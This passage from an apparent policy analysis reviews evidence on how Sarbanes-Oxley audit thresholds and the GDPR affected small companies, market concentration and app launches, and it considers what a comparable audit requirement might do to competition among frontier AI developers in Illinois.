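The cluster disappeared at about the time McCallen and colleagues found costs rising again, so its disappearance doesn't prove that audits had become cheap. Dharmapala points out that companies may stop avoiding a rule because complying is cheap or because avoiding it is expensive. Once the exemption was permanent, companies that planned to grow may also have seen less reason to wait.

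Ewens, Xiao and Xu (2024), in *Regulatory costs of being public*, found that companies cluster below three regulatory thresholds, and used this clustering to estimate what the rules cost. A company can easily stay below a threshold by borrowing instead of issuing shares, because the threshold counts shares but not debt, as CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Debt-Equity Choice When Securities Regulations are Scaled by Equity Values* (2016) explains. Borrowing too much is expensive, so the amount of extra debt a company accepts indicates how much it wants to avoid the rules. On this basis, Ewens and colleagues put the cost of the three sets of rules at 1.2 to 1.8 per cent of market value for companies near the thresholds, and 4.3 per cent for the median public company. These figures cover disclosure rules as well as the auditor requirement.

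In a 2022 draft, Ewens and colleagues reported that companies near the thresholds replaced equity with debt without changing their operations, whereas Gao and colleagues had found cuts in investment. The difference matters for competition because a company that invests less may become a weaker rival, while one that borrows more still sells the same products.

### Whether the law kept companies off the stock market

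Critics of Sarbanes-Oxley blamed it for a fall in the number of companies going public. Ewens and colleagues tested this in a draft paper covering 21,066 companies backed by venture capital. After 2000, these companies' average chance of going public in a given year was 0.95 per cent. The paper estimated that without Sarbanes-Oxley it would have been only slightly higher, at 0.96 per cent, because many of the candidates for going public were small enough to be exempt. Without any of the regulatory costs the paper measured, it would have been 1.4 per cent. Those costs explained only 7.4 per cent of the fall since the 1990s.

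GAO also considers the effect of exemptions unclear. It cites a study in which companies that qualified for a wider set of exemptions under a 2012 law were about 33 per cent more likely to complete a planned share offering. But the law changed several rules at once, so nobody can tell how much the audit exemption contributed.

Another study in GAO's review found that some smaller private companies sold themselves to a public company instead of going public. An AI start-up close to an audit threshold could also sell itself, and if a leading developer bought it, the market would lose a competitor. An audit costing a few million dollars would rarely be the main reason for such a sale, but it could contribute.

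RAND's *Do Benefits of Sarbanes-Oxley Justify the Costs?* notes that the small companies that left the stock market may have been opaque, risky or prone to misstating their accounts, so their departure was not necessarily a loss.

### What happened under Europe's data-protection law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, shows how compliance costs can change a technology market, although it doesn't require Illinois-style audits. In *Privacy & market concentration*, Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022) studied the vendors that supply websites with services such as advertising and visitor statistics. Throughout 2018 they visited more than 27,000 sites, using software that made them appear to be in France, and recorded each site's vendors.

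| | One week after the GDPR took effect | End of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Use of all vendors | Down 15% | Back to its earlier level |
| Concentration among all vendors | Up 17% | Back to its earlier level |
| Use of advertising vendors | Down 24% | Down 6% |
| Concentration among advertising vendors | Up 25.3% | Up 6.3% |

Websites dropped small vendors more readily than large ones, so Google and Facebook gained market share. Johnson and colleagues suggest that websites may have expected large vendors to offer better products or carry less legal risk. Something similar could happen to AI developers that are exempt from audits. A bank that wants an audit report might choose OpenAI over a start-up that has none. To win such customers, the start-up might have to buy an audit despite its exemption.

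The later figures for vendors are less certain than the early ones. Vendor use had been growing for years, so some of the recovery might have happened anyway. There was also no good group of unaffected websites for comparison. Regulators imposed no fines on this industry until late 2020, which may have encouraged websites to bring vendors back. Johnson and colleagues did not observe prices, so they could not tell whether websites paid more.

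The effects on mobile apps were much larger. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) followed 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. More than a third of the available apps left the store when the GDPR took effect, and the rate of new app releases fell by 47.2 per cent. In a survey of 650 German developers, one in seven had withdrawn an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had already developed. The survey reached only developers still in business, so it may understate the effect.

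The number of new apps that became popular fell almost as much as the total number of new apps. Developers can't reliably predict which apps will succeed, so a law that discourages marginal projects also prevents some successes. Janßen and colleagues estimate that the benefit to users would fall by 32 per cent in the long run. If an audit law deterred an AI start-up, the loss could also be much larger than the start-up's prospects had suggested.

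But the GDPR reduced revenue as well as raising costs, because apps could no longer use personal data so freely for advertising. In the study's economic model, a developer launches an app if its expected revenue is greater than its development cost. Suppose an app would earn €10,000 and cost €8,000 to develop. If the law raises the cost to €9,000, the developer still launches it. If the law also cuts revenue by €2,000, the app would lose €1,000, so the developer abandons it. An AI audit mainly raises costs, so the GDPR figures probably overstate the effect of an audit that costs the same. The app study also had no unaffected group for comparison, because the law applied to any app that handled Europeans' data.

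### A market with about five leading developers

Sarbanes-Oxley applies to thousands of companies in every industry, and most of the research is about whether they stayed on the stock market. A restaurant chain that leaves the stock market still competes with other restaurants. The studies can show that audit costs are a greater burden on small companies and that some will make an effort to avoid them, but they don't show what happened to prices or choice in the markets where those companies sell.

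The GDPR studies cover competition between products, but in markets that are cheap to enter. Google's app store gained about 200,000 new apps a quarter in 2016 and 2017, and many had so few users that a modest compliance cost could drive them out of the market. Training one model above the Illinois threshold costs more than $100 million, and only a few companies attempt it. Audit costs are more likely to matter to a mid-sized developer that is already short of money than to a company deciding whether to enter.

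The effect is also very hard to measure in a market this small. Dharmapala could detect avoidance because he had more than a thousand observations just below the threshold, while the Illinois threshold may have one or two developers near it in any year. If one of five leading developers left the market in 2029, customers would lose a fifth of their choices at the frontier, but economists would struggle to tell whether audits were the cause. They would have no similar group of unaudited developers for comparison, and the developer that left would probably have had several problems larger than the cost of its audits.
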